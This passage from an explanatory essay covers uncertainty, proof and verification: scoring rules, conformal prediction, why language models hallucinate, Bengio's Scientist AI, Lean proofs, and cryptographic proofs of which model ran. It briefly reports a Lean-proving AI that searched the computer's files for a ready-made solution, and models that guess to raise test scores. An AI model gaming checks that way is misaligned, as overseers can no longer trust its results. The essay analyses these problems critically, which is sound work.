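Her stated probability doesn't affect the last term, and the squared gap is zero only if q equals p. She therefore expects to do best by stating exactly what she thinks. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

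Some natural scoring rules are not proper. The office could, for example, score a caseworker by the unsquared gap between her stated probability and the outcome. If her credence in fraud were 30%, she would expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 for reporting it honestly, but only 0.30 for claiming that there was no chance of fraud, so she would do better by hiding her doubts. Under a proper rule, she expects to score best by reporting her actual credence, though she will still score badly if her credences are foolish.

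### Chance and ignorance

Suppose thousands of tosses have shown that one coin is fair, and nothing is known about a second coin. A credence of 50% in heads can be reasonable for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the credence for the tested coin should hardly change. For the unknown coin, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now have a credence of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next toss will land heads.

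Engineers call the uncertainty about the tested coin aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance, and the extra uncertainty about the unknown coin epistemic, meaning it comes from ignorance. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, traces epistemic uncertainty in models to limited, biased or incomplete training data. More data can reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible.

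Whether uncertainty about a welfare claimant looks like chance depends on what information the model has. A claimant either hid income last year or did not, so no chance is left. But if honest and fraudulent claimants look alike in the welfare office's records, training on more records of the same type will not separate them, and the remaining uncertainty will look like chance even though a payslip can quickly remove it.

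The cost formula gives the same answer for both kinds, so some want more than a single number. Manchingal's networks can assign probability to a set of classes without dividing it among the members. In one of her examples, two faces of a die are hidden. If a hidden face comes up in a third of the rolls, the share of either one could be anything from zero to a third. A range like this shows how much the model has failed to learn, but it may not settle a decision. If the probability of fraud lies between 5% and 30%, and the threshold for an inquiry is 9.1%, the office needs a further rule to decide whether to open one.

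Someone who wants only probabilities can reply that the difference between the coins already shows up in a person's other credences, such as how confident she would be of another head after seeing ten. That is true of an ideal reasoner, but a caseworker who sees one number on her screen has no access to the other credences.

A number can also obscure where its support came from. *Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a distance from several sensors. If someone removes the range sensor, the system may stay confident because of a stored map, even though its current observations no longer support the estimate. The paper therefore proposes recording support from observation separately from support from other sources, and marking each claim as certified, rejected or unresolved. These distinctions worked in controlled tests, but tests on natural data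 did not show that the approach works in practice.

### Declining to answer

A classifier that is unsure can pass the case to a person. C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when it should. If a mistake costs M, a review by a person costs R, and the likeliest label has probability p, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M. The program should answer only if this is less than R, which means only if

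p > 1 − R / M

When a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, the program should answer only if its probability of being right is above 90%. Casey and Niblett's cut-offs of 5% and 95% would be right if a mistake cost 20 times as much as a judge's time. The rule assumes that the reviewer gets the case right. It also means that people in unusual circumstances will wait longest for an answer, because predictions about them tend to be the least certain.

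Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, gives a set of possible answers that widens as the model becomes less sure. Suppose a program sorts photographs of rashes by diagnosis, and a clinic wants the set to contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. In the simplest version, the clinic does the following:

1. It sets aside 99 photographs with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
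2. For each one, it computes a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis whose strangeness score would be 0.85 or less, meaning every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

If the model assigns a new patient a 55% probability of eczema, 30% of psoriasis and 10% of a fungal infection, the set contains eczema and psoriasis. With a clearer photograph, the set might contain only eczema.

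The method works even with uncalibrated probabilities or a bad model, though a bad model will produce large sets. It does need the new patient to be exchangeable with the 99, which means that if someone shuffled all 100 cases, no one could tell which was new. The new patient's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n cases set aside and an allowed error rate of α, the clinic takes the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

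The 90% is an average over patients and over the possible choices of the 99 photographs, so it does not guarantee the same rate for each patient. For example, calling every welfare claim honest is right 99% of the time but wrong about every fraudulent claim. Similarly, the clinic's sets might contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with common conditions but for a much smaller share of those with rare ones.

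A clinic can run the method separately for each group it cares about, if it has enough cases from each. But statisticians have shown that when the features of a case vary continuously, no method can give each patient a personal guarantee without further assumptions, unless it returns sets too large to be useful. The method's guarantee no longer holds when new patients stop resembling the old ones.

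### Why language models guess

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Engineers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, attribute hallucinations to ordinary statistical pressures.

Some of the pressure comes from the earliest stage of training, when a model learns to match the distribution of its training text. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in that text. If it has not learned the date, it will still spread its probability over plausible dates, because such sentences usually contain dates, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that models that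 predict text well should make such errors even in ideal conditions. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program with a database and a calculator could answer what it can look up or calculate and otherwise return "I don't know". Later training is supposed to push models toward answering this way, and they blame grading for its limited success. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with only a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse on average. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when uncertain will rank higher. Nine of the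 ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions to each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t). A model whose chance of being right is p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. This is the cost formula again, with t / (1 − t) as the cost of a wrong answer and the lost point as the cost of staying silent. A target of 50% sets the penalty at 1, 75% at 3 and 90% at 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.) A test could go further by asking for the probability itself and applying a proper scoring rule.

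The mathematics proves that guessing raises scores on such tests, but not that test scores are the main reason models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of grading but adds that the people whose ratings help train models often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, new grading rules alone would not fully solve the problem.

### Scientist AI

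The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system called Scientist AI that gives the probability that a statement is true, instead of asserting the statement as a chatbot would. "It has a sense of humility that it isn't sure about the answer," he told *The Guardian*, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), starts from the fact that several theories usually fit the same data, so a system that picks one of them will be overconfident. Scientist AI would instead average the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. If a theory with a weight of 0.7 gave an event a probability of 90%, and the only other theory, with a weight of 0.3, gave it 20%, the system would return 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 ×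 0.2 = 69%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Before training, software would rewrite most source texts as records of who claimed what. A blog post about a migraine cure would become "on this date, this author claimed that the drug cures migraine", and the predictor would still have to estimate the probability that the drug works. The same step would change "fraud indicator: yes" in the welfare office's files to "a program flagged this claim on this date".

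The system would then learn to predict which statements are true given those records. Its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers, such as whether people liked them. Bengio and colleagues hope this will keep the system from adjusting its answers to get a result. They call such a system honest, meaning calibrated and not strategic, and accept that it can still be wrong.

A final check would estimate how much harm releasing an answer might do compared with withholding it. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system would return "noprediction". Unlike Chow's rule, which withholds answers that are too uncertain, this check would withhold answers that are dangerous. The system would express ordinary doubt as a middling probability.

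Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would favour that pattern. The proof doesn't cover misuse, or harm from mistakes caused by missing data or too little computing power, which are the mistakes a benefit claimant has most reason to fear. They measure safety against what the data support, which may differ from the truth. They list requirements for the step that rewrites source texts but give no finished algorithm for it.

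Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the system. In July 2026, LawZero announced a gift of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating the system's core components (LawZero, 2026). Canada and Germany followed in September with up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These would initially estimate the probability that another AI system's action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Whoever sets the limit will have to decide how many harmless actions are worth blocking to stop a harmful one.

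## What a formal proof establishes

Bengio wants Scientist AI to estimate how probable a statement is. If someone can write the statement in an exact enough language, a computer can check a proof of it, which is stronger than an estimate. Mathematicians have had programs to check proofs since the late 1960s, and AI systems now write many of the proofs.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks arguments written in a formal language. Take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even. An odd number is one more than twice some whole number, and an even number is twice some whole number. In formal terms, the claim is that if m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1, there is a number c such that m + n = 2c. The author of a proof has to supply c and show that it works. If she supplies a + b + 1, Lean checks that

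(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1)

and accepts the proof. If she supplies a + b, the left side is too large by 2 and Lean rejects it.

Authors rarely write out every step of a formal proof. They use short commands called tactics, which search for the steps and fill them in. A small program called the kernel then checks the completed proof against a fixed set of rules, so it will reject an invalid proof produced by a faulty tactic.

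This is why a proof's author doesn't need to be reliable. If someone claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying, however she found the numbers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 open conjectures from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other models settled none. Astra's failure on the other 66 is no reason to doubt its two proofs, because the kernel checked and accepted them.

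A reliabilist can explain this easily. Someone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it is relying on Lean's kernel, whatever she thinks of the proof's author. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whereas a face-recognition system may be reliable for one group of people and unreliable for another.

### What still needs trust

Lean proofs normally use up to three axioms beyond the rules of Lean's logic. One treats statements that imply each other as equal. Another treats equivalent objects, such as 1/2 and 2/4, as equal. The third lets a mathematician pick an element from any non-empty collection without explaining how. Few mathematicians object to these axioms, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. If the axioms did contradict each other, Lean would accept proofs of every statement, including false ones.

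The kernel could also contain a bug, and a proof's author could try to get around the kernel. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report that an AI system they built at Meta to write Lean proofs searched the computer's files for a ready-made solution. They also reran another system, AxProverBase, and had to discard 35 of its accepted proofs because they used a command that checks calculations by running them as ordinary compiled code. Such a proof depends on the compiler as well as the kernel.

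Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker called Comparator, which its developers designed to work even when an author tries to cheat. It compiles the original statement and the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that the author has not altered the statement or any definition it depends on, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Adamczewski and Bloom say that readers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs.

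### A correct proof of the wrong statement

None of these checks compares the formal statement with what people meant by it. Suppose the welfare office deducts old debts from benefits and wants a guarantee that no payment will ever come out negative. An engineer writes the following, where b is the benefit and d is the deduction:

```
theorem never_negative (b d : ℕ) : 0 ≤ b - d := Nat.zero_le (b - d)
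```

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof after it. The proof cites a library fact, that no natural number is less than zero, and Lean accepts it. But ℕ means that b, d and the result of the subtraction are all natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so Lean evaluates 300 − 500 as 0. The theorem is true, but it doesn't apply to the office's payment software, which uses ordinary subtraction and will record a payment of −200. If the engineer had written ℤ, which stands for the integers, the statement would have been false and Lean would have rejected any proof of it.

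Experts make this kind of mistake too. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Google DeepMind maintains the collection, and people review every contribution. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match their sources. About a third of the mistakes came from overlooking, as the engineer did, how Lean treats numbers and operations. Nearly half misrepresented the source in some other way, for example by leaving out a condition. The project also audited a sample of 100 statements and found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Of these, seven were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended.

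Moalla and colleagues found an example in the same collection. Their AI system disproved a formal version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the conjecture that every smooth four-dimensional space that is like a sphere in a certain loose sense really is a sphere. The formal version had left out the requirement that the space be Hausdorff, meaning that any two different points have surroundings that do not overlap. Geometers take this requirement for granted, but without it some spaces meet the formal conditions and are not spheres. The disproof was correct and exposed the omission, but it had no bearing on the real conjecture.

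Sometimes the original problem is misstated. In November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved Erdős's problem 124 in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat, Kevin Buzzard wanted someone to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, then explained that Erdős had published two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one from the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it later. If so, Aristotle proved the statement Erdős wrote but not the one he intended.

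The risk depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests AI systems on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, describes the risk as relatively low for these conjectures because their statements use little besides integers and elementary operations. The risk is higher when a statement depends on a long chain of definitions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

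If a result has no Lean proof, a reader has to follow the argument herself, trust someone who has, or judge how likely the model is to be right. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these results may contain errors. A Lean proof rules out a sign error in the formal argument, so the main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed this match for the formal statements in the release.

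One of the results with a Lean proof is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even good approximate answers are very hard to find. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the day after the release, reported that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, told him the text "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". If the formal statement correctly expresses the conjecture, mathematicians can be confident that the conjecture is true before any of them understands why.

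Checking a Lean proof also does not check the paper published with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper and a Lean proof. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. There is good reason to trust the formal statement, because OpenAI took it almost unchanged from the *Formal Conjectures* collection. So there is strong support for the theorem, but the Lean check gives a mathematician no reason to rely on any particular step in the paper.

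Using a statement that other people wrote beforehand is a good way to guard against a convenient mistranslation. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its existing statements also helped confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials that Levent Alpöge settled with the help of the AI model Claude Fable.

Mathematicians do not yet appear to have confirmed the October release as a whole. The major claims were unconfirmed when it came out, and the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many of the leading mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October were critical of how AI companies had handled their results.

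Two more results that OpenAI announced that week differ sharply in how well established they are. One refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that OpenAI had it verified in Lean and planned to release the argument and the Lean version. The other is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct, so for now outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the result.

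A Lean proof also does not show that a result is new or that its author has given proper credit. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper drew on recent ideas without properly citing them.

### Proofs that nobody reads

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, retell it, teach it and use it in their own work, and they find mistakes along the way. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs of a program's correctness could never earn the same trust, because they are so long and dull that nobody would read and share them in this way.

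The kernel's checking addresses part of this objection. It is as strict for a long proof as for a short one, and it has been applied to a proof of 7,124 lines from Moalla and colleagues' system. People can then concentrate on the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. The social process continues, but it is mostly about what the statements mean. The *Formal Conjectures* project has added more than 2,000 test statements, which are simple facts that should be provable if its definitions are right. It also uses AI systems to try to prove and disprove its conjectures, because a surprisingly easy result often means that a statement contains a mistake.

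But mathematicians also read proofs to learn from them. Physics World reports that the mathematician David Bessis argues they may gain less from proofs verified in Lean, because people cannot always follow them. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the proofs in their study are correct but not yet properly "digested". Bloom understood one of them better only after recasting it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. It seems that an unread proof can justify believing a theorem, contrary to what De Millo and his co-authors argued, but they seem to have been right that something is lost when nobody reads it.

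They also objected that the specification of a real operating system or compiler can fill volumes, and that nobody believes it is complete. If people cannot read and judge the specification, they cannot tell what the proof has established, even with a better kernel.

### Programs in a physical world

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone tried, but it establishes nothing that the specification leaves out. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

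The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform. Mathematicians prove things about abstract objects, but a running program is a physical process in a machine. A memory chip can fail, or a processor can behave differently from how its manual describes. Only observation and testing can establish whether the machine does what the proof describes.

Many computer scientists replied that they had never claimed otherwise. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also assumes that the steel is as strong as the supplier promised, but the calculation is still useful. A proof about a program removes one large source of failure and leaves a list of assumptions for others to test.

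Tests of verified software have shown both the benefits of proof and its limits. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs in the years up to 2011 and found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found errors only outside the verified parts. But in 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about the unverified software around the verified parts.

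Fetzer's argument also applies to Lean, since its kernel runs on a physical computer. Someone who believes a theorem because a machine accepted it is partly relying on the hardware. Rerunning the check on a different machine makes an undetected fault very unlikely but not impossible. For an office's software, showing that the office ran the verified program at all also calls for cryptographic proof.

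### What a robustness proof covers

It is hard to write a specification for a neural network that recognises faces or fraud, because engineers train such networks when they cannot state the rule themselves. But they can often prove a narrower property, such as robustness. Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can change the label a network gives it. A robustness proof establishes that the label for a given input will stay the same if no part of the input changes by more than some small amount ε.

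Suppose the welfare office's model were a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1: v, for how much a claimant's pay varies, and t, for how long she has held her jobs. The network computes

h = max(0, v − t)  score = 0.36 + 0.5 × h

For the woman with two part-time jobs, v is 0.9 and t is 0.2, so h is 0.7 and her score is 0.71. If each input can change by up to 0.1, v lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and t lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so h lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the score lies between 0.61 and 0.81. All of these scores are above the threshold of 0.5, which proves that no such change would remove the flag.

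The woman is honest, so the network is wrong to flag her, and the proof guarantees that it will keep making this mistake if her data change slightly. A network that flagged everyone would be perfectly robust. Robustness can also be undesirable. If a claimant's income is just below a legal limit, a small increase should change the result.

Large networks are harder to check this way because the ranges widen from layer to layer, and a range that crosses the threshold doesn't show whether the label can change. Exact methods avoid this problem but can take too long to be practical. The proof may also assume arithmetic without rounding errors. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors in real computers can change the label at inputs where a verifier had certified it as stable.

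Stronger proofs are possible when people can say what a network ought to do. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of prototype networks for preventing collisions between drones. They used distances, speeds and angles to specify how a network should respond to, for example, a slower aircraft far away. No comparable specification exists for networks that predict fraud or creditworthiness.

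### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

David Dalrymple and others, including Bengio, want developers to give guarantees about much more general systems. Their proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a certificate that the system meets the specification, to the extent that the world model is accurate. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their systems are safe, much as those responsible for other critical infrastructure already must.

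Critics object that nobody can write a complete specification of harm. An engineer can forbid a system from releasing more than a stated amount of a listed chemical, but harm also includes misleading a patient or ruining someone's reputation, and any list will leave out harms that nobody thought of. If developers instead train a model to recognise harm, the verifier can at most show that this model gives the system's actions low harm scores. Those scores are predictions and can be wrong in the same ways as a fraud flag.

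If "creditworthy" means "will repay within two years", a bank can state it exactly, but whether an applicant will repay does not follow from any axioms. If it means "deserves a loan", people disagree about how to state it. The bank could still prove useful properties of its program, such as that it never reads an applicant's postcode or that changing only the recorded sex never changes the result. Such proofs would not show that a particular applicant will repay.

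Andrew Dickson made a similar criticism of the world model in 2024, arguing that our models of physical and biological systems are too rough, and our measurements too incomplete, to support strong guarantees about what an AI system will cause. This is Fetzer's objection on a larger scale. Supporters can reply that a guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and that developers can begin with narrow settings where the physics is well understood. This makes the proposal more plausible, but the limit is still only as trustworthy as the world model used to calculate it.

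Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. Since then, AI systems have made proofs much cheaper. Moalla and colleagues' system solved 670 of 672 university competition problems for an average of about $9 each. But people had already written the problem statements in Lean, and even mathematicians often make mistakes when translating precise questions into it. Translating what counts as harm is much harder, and no developer is known to have produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI system.

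## What a cryptographic proof establishes

Even if engineers have proved that the welfare office's program meets its specification, a claimant who gets a letter cannot tell whether the office ran that program on her claim, or whether someone edited the result afterwards. Cryptographic tools make it possible to check such things, but a file can pass every check and still contain false information.

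### Hashes, signatures and content credentials

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string that works as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the office publishes the hash of a case file today, anyone who hashes the file next year and gets the same string can conclude that the file is unchanged. But if accounting software records a shortfall that never happened, as the Post Office's Horizon system did in Britain, a hash of the false record will still match it.

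A digital signature links a document to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses the secret key to compute the signature and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the secret key and that the document has not changed since. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) gives the example of a forged MIT certificate. If MIT signs its certificates, an employer can reject a forgery. But if the registrar signs a certificate for a degree that the student never finished, the signature is still valid even though the certificate is false.

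The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) applies signatures to the history of a file. Its Content Credentials contain assertions, each of which C2PA's guidance describes as "a statement made by an actor about an asset". A photograph's credential might record which camera took it and which program cropped it. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that the history can have gaps, because someone may modify a file without updating the record. The credentials establish that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that it comes from a trusted signer. The World Privacy Forum points out that certified authorities decide which signals to trust. The credentials don't establish that the recorded history is true, so a photographer who pays actors to stage an arrest can publish the picture with valid credentials.

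### Proving which model ran

The provider of an AI model could sign a statement that a certain model wrote a reply. But Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such a receipt comes from the party the customer suspects of cheating. The provider may have saved money by running a smaller model, and the text alone won't reveal it. A zero-knowledge proof of inference, which means running a trained model on an input, lets the customer check this without trusting the provider:

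1. The provider commits to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by publishing a fingerprint of them. One method is to hash the weights in pieces, then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left. The provider can later reveal any piece and show that it belongs to the whole, which takes about 20 hashes if there are a million pieces, but it cannot substitute other weights.
2. It runs the model on the input and records the intermediate results.
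3. It computes and publishes a proof that the committed weights turn this input into this output.
4. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the input, the output and the proof can run a checking program, without ever seeing the weights.

It may seem impossible to check a long calculation without repeating it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a common way of doing so, called the sumcheck protocol. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying numbers and adding up the products, so the provider mainly has to prove that its sums are right. Take a tiny sum. The provider claims that the values of

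f(x, y) = 2xy + 3x + y

add up to 10 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The provider first adds up the two cases for y and sends the result as a formula in x, 8x + 1. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10 (1 + 9), then picks a random value for x, say 5, where the formula gives 41. The provider now sends f with x fixed at 5, which is 11y + 15. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 41 (15 + 26), as they should. The checker picks a random y, say 7, and gets 92. Finally it confirms that f(5, 7) is also 92.

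A provider that claimed a total of 12 would have to begin with a false formula, such as 10x + 1. Two different lines meet at most once, so the false formula will almost certainly give a wrong value at a random x. At x = 5, it gives 51 instead of 41. The provider then needs another false formula in the next round to defend that value, and the final check exposes it.

The protocol saves no work on four cases, but each round halves the number of cases, so a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. In a real system, the checker uses the commitment to confirm the values it needs at the end. The provider usually gets the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, and it cannot easily steer the results. It can therefore publish one proof for everyone. For steps that are awkward to write as sums, the provider shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

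A cryptographic proof is a probabilistic guarantee, unlike a proof in Lean, because a false claim has an extremely small chance of passing verification by luck. For the system that *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes, the chance that luck in any one round lets a false claim escape detection is at most 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, under standard assumptions about hash functions.

### What the proofs cost and cover

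As recently as November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called these proofs impractical for production. It cited zkLLM, a system from 2024 that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. Newer systems can prove a whole reply at once, and they are also faster:

| | zkLLM (2024) | Sable (2026) | FlashProve (2026) |
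|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model reported | 13 billion parameters | 32.5 billion | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token |
| Graphics processor | A100 | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 |
| Tokens processed per second of proving | 2.6 | 44 | About 110 |
| Size of one proof | Under 0.2 MB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

(Sable's figures are for a text of 4,096 tokens. The processors and security levels differ, so the speeds are only a rough comparison.)

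Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026 as a research prototype. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Generating the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. By Anthropic's account in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At its reported rate, FlashProve would take about nine seconds. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. Sable proofs can leak information about the weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

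The proofs are still slow without a powerful graphics processor. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times of 104 to 526 seconds on an ordinary processor for versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, processing just 16 tokens. A program that scores loan applicants is usually far smaller than any language model, so proving time should be less of an obstacle.

A customer also needs to know what a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the single token that follows a stretch of up to 1,024 tokens. Solberg adds that it does not check random sampling, and that a reply the provider cut short will pass as a shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops.

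Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because the usual floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results from run to run. The two versions do not always produce the same words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the usual way matched the whole-number version's top-ranked token at every position. An honest provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version for its replies to pass an exact check.

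Song's system works with the model as providers normally run it. It checks a random sample of the calculation and allows for small rounding differences. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation on every reply and still pass. Checking a larger sample closes most of this gap but takes more computing. Song chose the settings to catch cruder cheating, such as swapping in a smaller model, which affects nearly all of the calculation.

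### A valid proof of a misleading score

Suppose a regulator has approved a bank's credit model and the bank has published its fingerprint. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay:

score = 0.20 + 0.12 × income in tens of thousands of pounds

An applicant says on the phone that she earns sixteen thousand pounds, and the clerk hears sixty. The model returns 0.20 + 0.12 × 6 = 0.92. With her real income it would have returned 0.20 + 0.12 × 1.6 = 0.39. The bank attaches a proof to the score, and the regulator checks it. The proof is valid because the approved model does return 0.92 for an income of £60,000, but the applicant may now get a loan she cannot repay.

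Improving the proof of the calculation would not catch the clerk's mistake. If the bank also used the proof to keep her income private, an outsider checking it could not see the wrong number. The bank could require a payslip signed by her employer and prove that the income in the calculation matches it. That would catch the clerk's error, but the score would then depend on whether the employer had reported her pay correctly.

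Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem. A blockchain is a record of which many computers keep identical copies, and each computer checks every new entry against the rules. The computers can check a payment in the blockchain's own currency because everything they need is in the record. If the payment was for a parcel, they cannot tell whether the parcel arrived. According to *Astraea* (2018), the computers can agree that a piece of data is on the chain, but not that it is valid. Contracts that depend on outside events rely on oracles, which are people, sensors or services that report those events to the chain. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that financial services built on blockchains lost over $400 million in 2022 in 41 attacks that manipulated oracles.

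*Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) compares oracles to sense organs, and the oracle problem to the philosophical problem of how anyone knows about the external world. In its example of a contract for orange juice, someone can put the shipping records on the chain, but the buyer then has to trust the factory's records, and after that the growers' harvest records. Each new record is another report from outside, like the payslip. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) notes that the difficulty affects digital systems in general. A welfare office that doesn't use a blockchain still faces it whenever a clerk types in a claimant's wages.

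### When several models agree

One response to the oracle problem is to ask several sources and accept the majority's answer. *Astraea* has people vote on whether a statement is true, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* tests groups of AI agents that decide which bets a prediction market should pay. A service works the same way if it marks an answer "verified" because several models gave it. Their agreement is statistical evidence rather than a formal or cryptographic proof, and its strength depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

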